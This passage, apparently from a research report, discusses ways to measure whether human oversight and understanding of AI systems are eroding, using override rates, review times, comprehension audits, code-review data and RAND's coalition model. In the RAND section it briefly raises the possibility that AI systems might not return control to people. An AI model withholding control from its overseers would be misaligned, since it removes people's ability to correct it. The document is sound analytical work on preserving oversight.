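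*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organisations assess whether they could return decisions to people. Returning decisions would require keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. Training records can help with the assessment because they show how long new staff take to become competent, which is a cautious estimate of how long an operator would wait for additional trained staff.

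### Override rates and review times

Organisations could collect some other measures from records they may already keep. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the AI has authority over. He is more interested in trends than in any single figure.

Override rates are easy to misread because skilled and unskilled managers can have the same rate. Suppose 2% of the AI's proposals are bad, and the managers catch half of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of the good ones. They override 5.9% of all proposals. Managers with no skill who rejected 5.9% of proposals at random would have the same override rate, but they would catch only 5.9% of the bad ones.

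A falling override rate is ambiguous too, because people have less to override when the AI improves. It supports the concern only if bad proposals are as common as before, which the operator would have to check by having outside experts review a random sample of proposals. If bad proposals became rarer as quickly as overrides did, the managers might be as good as ever at catching them.

Very short reviews are more informative than long ones. A manager with 300 proposals to review in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If reading the evidence for one proposal takes ten minutes, the manager can't be checking most of them properly, which would be evidence of overload rather than lost skill. If review time per proposal held steady as the number of proposals grew, overload would be a less likely explanation for missed faults.

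Chan and colleagues suggest using software to record how AI researchers divide their time, including how much they spend reviewing AI's work. But a manager who spends 20 minutes on a review might be careful or might be confused. Chan and colleagues warn that such software can't measure mental effort, and that people may do some of their most important thinking away from the screen. The software could also invade employees' privacy.

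### Whether enough newcomers are learning

The number of people starting training is an earlier warning of a shortage than the size of the workforce. Suppose a country needs 300 specialists in grid protection and each works for 30 years. It then needs about ten newly qualified people a year. If training takes six years and only four people started this year, the country can predict a shortage long before the workforce shrinks much.

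An intake of four newcomers a year would support the concern if the work still needed 300 people. It would be less worrying if better tools let 120 people do the job, including in an emergency. Ten newcomers a year would be reassuring only if they could find faults without AI. The most useful comparison is between their scores on planted faults and their predecessors' scores after the same amount of training. If newcomers who learned with AI did equally well, that would be strong evidence against the second premise in that field.

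Total staff numbers are a much weaker measure. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers at an AI company can change because of funding or a new strategy. It could even rise as AI improves, because people become more valuable while they are still needed for the work AI can't do. So a company might hire more researchers while each understood less of what it was building.

### Asking people to predict and explain

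Researchers can directly test how well people predict what a system will do. They could describe a new situation to the grid's engineers, such as a heatwave with one major line out of service, and ask what settings the AI will choose and how the network will respond. Then they would run the AI and a simulator and compare the results with the engineers' answers. Falling accuracy over several years would support the concern, while stable accuracy as the grid became more complicated would count against it.

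These scores can be misleading if most cases are routine. If the AI leaves 95% of settings unchanged, someone who always predicts "no change" will be right 95% of the time. Researchers should compare engineers' scores with that rule's score and include plenty of cases where the AI does change something. They should also score predictions about the AI separately from predictions about the grid, because an engineer might know which setting the AI will choose without realising that it is dangerous, or be surprised by the choice but see immediately that it will overload a line.

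Bodkin and colleagues instead propose "comprehension audits", in which outside experts choose a piece of an AI company's research, such as an experiment or a change to how it trains models. The staff responsible then answer questions about it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, without using AI to work out the answers. They must explain the design, how the software behaves and why they made their main decisions. At least one of them must have a good answer to each important question. They don't have to explain why the AI model itself behaves as it does, since often nobody in the field can.

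If the staff fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the staff can show that they understand it. The auditors give short notice so that the staff have little time to cram.

A fairly small number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of the company's projects would fail, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Passing 17 audits in a row would be only moderately reassuring, because the true failure rate could still be as high as about 16%.

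The biggest doubt about these audits is whether the grades would accurately reflect what staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried the audits at a company, and they say their grading rules need refinement. A fluent speaker may seem to understand more than a shy colleague, and auditors who depend on the company for access or income may be reluctant to fail anyone. Predictions are easier to grade fairly because the answer doesn't depend on the examiner's opinion, but explanations can cover more, including why the staff rejected other designs.

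### Changes that no person has read

Software offers some of the best existing data on how closely people look at AI's work. Bodkin and colleagues studied proposed changes to 224 organisations' public AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The organisations accepted between 54,000 and 162,000 of these changes per quarter. The study compared early 2024, before programmers commonly used AI agents, with the nine months to June 2026.

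Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, about the same share as before. The share was usually lower for changes with signs of AI use, by a median of 8 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the study gave each contributor equal weight. The biggest difference was for accounts that submit changes in bulk. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from those accounts, compared with about half in early 2024. Among projects active throughout the study, they reviewed about 40%.

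Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with signs of AI use and 46% for other changes. Reviewers may have been reading less carefully, but the median regular contributor also submitted 183% more code. If a contributor's code triples and comments per line fall to 40% of the old rate, reviewers still write 20% more comments in total. AI may also write longer code for the same task, or make fewer of the small mistakes that reviewers used to comment on.

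These figures support the claim that human attention is spread more thinly. They are much weaker evidence that people understand less, because someone can approve a change without reading it or read it without leaving a formal review. Only 17% of changes had traceable AI use by the end of the study, and some of the others probably involved AI too. Private companies may also work quite differently from public projects.

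A company could learn more by comparing how often faults later turn up in changes that people did and didn't review, as Chan and colleagues suggest. If unreviewed changes had no more faults than reviewed ones, review might not be worth the time, at least for finding faults. But companies usually send their riskiest changes to people, which would make review look less effective than it is. Choosing changes for full review at random would solve that problem. Some faults would still escape notice, especially if the company designed its tests around the mistakes that people make.

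### RAND's measures of who decides

Moon and Boudreaux, of the research organisation RAND, instead measure "decisive coalitions", which are groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every one of its members. Their mathematical model, which comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions, measures how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

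For example, suppose five human managers decide on changes to the grid by majority vote. Any three can settle the matter, so there are ten minimal winning coalitions. If the operator gives two AI systems a vote each, a majority becomes four out of seven, and there are 35 minimal winning coalitions. The managers could still outvote the AI systems, but only five of these coalitions consist entirely of people.

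According to Moon and Boudreaux, people can lose influence when an organisation removes them from a decision, gives AI systems a say in it, or lets AI control which options people see. Boudreaux considers the last of these the subtlest, because people may never learn about the options the AI left out. In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux suggest using the distance from that state as a warning sign, and setting minimum levels of human participation for important areas such as critical infrastructure.

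RAND's measures are a sensible way to track formal authority, but they do not measure understanding. In the original grid example, the coalitions stay entirely human while the managers lose the ability to spot a bad setting, so a stable result would not count against the concern. A shift of decisions from people to AI would support the concern indirectly, since people who no longer make decisions get less practice. Lists of what AI may do without human approval, which Chan and colleagues recommend keeping, also do not measure understanding.

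Boudreaux connects authority with understanding when he explains why the end state might be permanent. AI systems might not return control, people might no longer have the skills to take it back, and removing AI from so many organisations would be expensive and complicated. Planted faults and drills could test whether people still have the skills. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making.

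### Anthropic's study of conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also provides little evidence about this risk, although its subject sounds relevant. The study used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. It estimated how often conversations had "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

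According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgements and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Moderate or severe cases made up roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest share of any topic, and less than 1% of those about software development.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. The true rates could be higher, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

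In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why, but users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different kinds of people may have started leaving ratings. Users also rated these cases more favourably than average, which suggests that user satisfaction would be a poor measure of whether AI is weakening people's judgement.

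The low rates are not evidence against a gradual loss of understanding. The study covered one company's consumer chatbot, looked at each conversation separately and filtered out purely technical ones before rating the rest. A young engineer who asked Claude for a protection setting every day and never learned to calculate one would probably not appear in the results. Sharma and colleagues also say that losing a skill is not disempowering in itself. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars, for example, can still get where they want with GPS. For the same reason, the rising trend is not much evidence for the concern.

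### Results that should change a reader's mind

Most of the data that would settle the question do not exist yet. Bodkin and colleagues report that no leading AI company has published measures of how well its staff understand AI's work. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators, who could test this understanding, but neither company's commitment includes testing its staff.

Some organisations will not want to publish poor results. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and publish industry-wide totals, while outside researchers develop surveys and time-tracking software. Regulators of power, aviation and medicine could also require tests with planted faults. They would need to check that the tests took place, since the US aviation regulator encouraged manual flying for years without knowing how much of it pilots did.

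The results in the table would be most persuasive together. If unaided detection fell but drills went well, that would be evidence of deskilling, not of a catastrophic risk.

| Question | Result that should increase concern | Result that should reduce it | Data today | Who could collect the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does using AI erode people's checking ability? | In a randomised rollout, aided detection rises and unaided detection falls year after year | Unaided detection stays stable for years, or cheap training preserves it | Before-and-after studies and short trials | Employers and universities, using planted faults |
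| Do newcomers learn to check? | They find fewer planted faults than their predecessors did after the same training | They do equally well without AI | Short learning trials and hiring figures | Professional bodies and training schools |
| Can people take over in time? | In unannounced drills, recovery takes longer than emergency supplies last | Staff who have never worked without AI recover with days to spare | Tests of pilots and reactor operators, but little on AI-run systems | Operators, with regulators watching |
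| Do other checks fill the gap? | The faults people miss also get past backups, simulators and other AI models | Independent checks catch nearly all of them | Studies of errors that AI models share | Regulators, using models from several companies |
| Do AI developers understand what they build? | Staff increasingly fail comprehension audits and predict their systems' behaviour less well | They keep passing as AI does more of the work | Review rates and comments in public code | Outside evaluators inside AI companies |
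| Is the problem widespread? | Power, finance, healthcare and software all show the same decline and slow recovery | The decline is limited to a few jobs, or other countries keep the skills | No comparable figures across sectors | Governments, from confidential reports |
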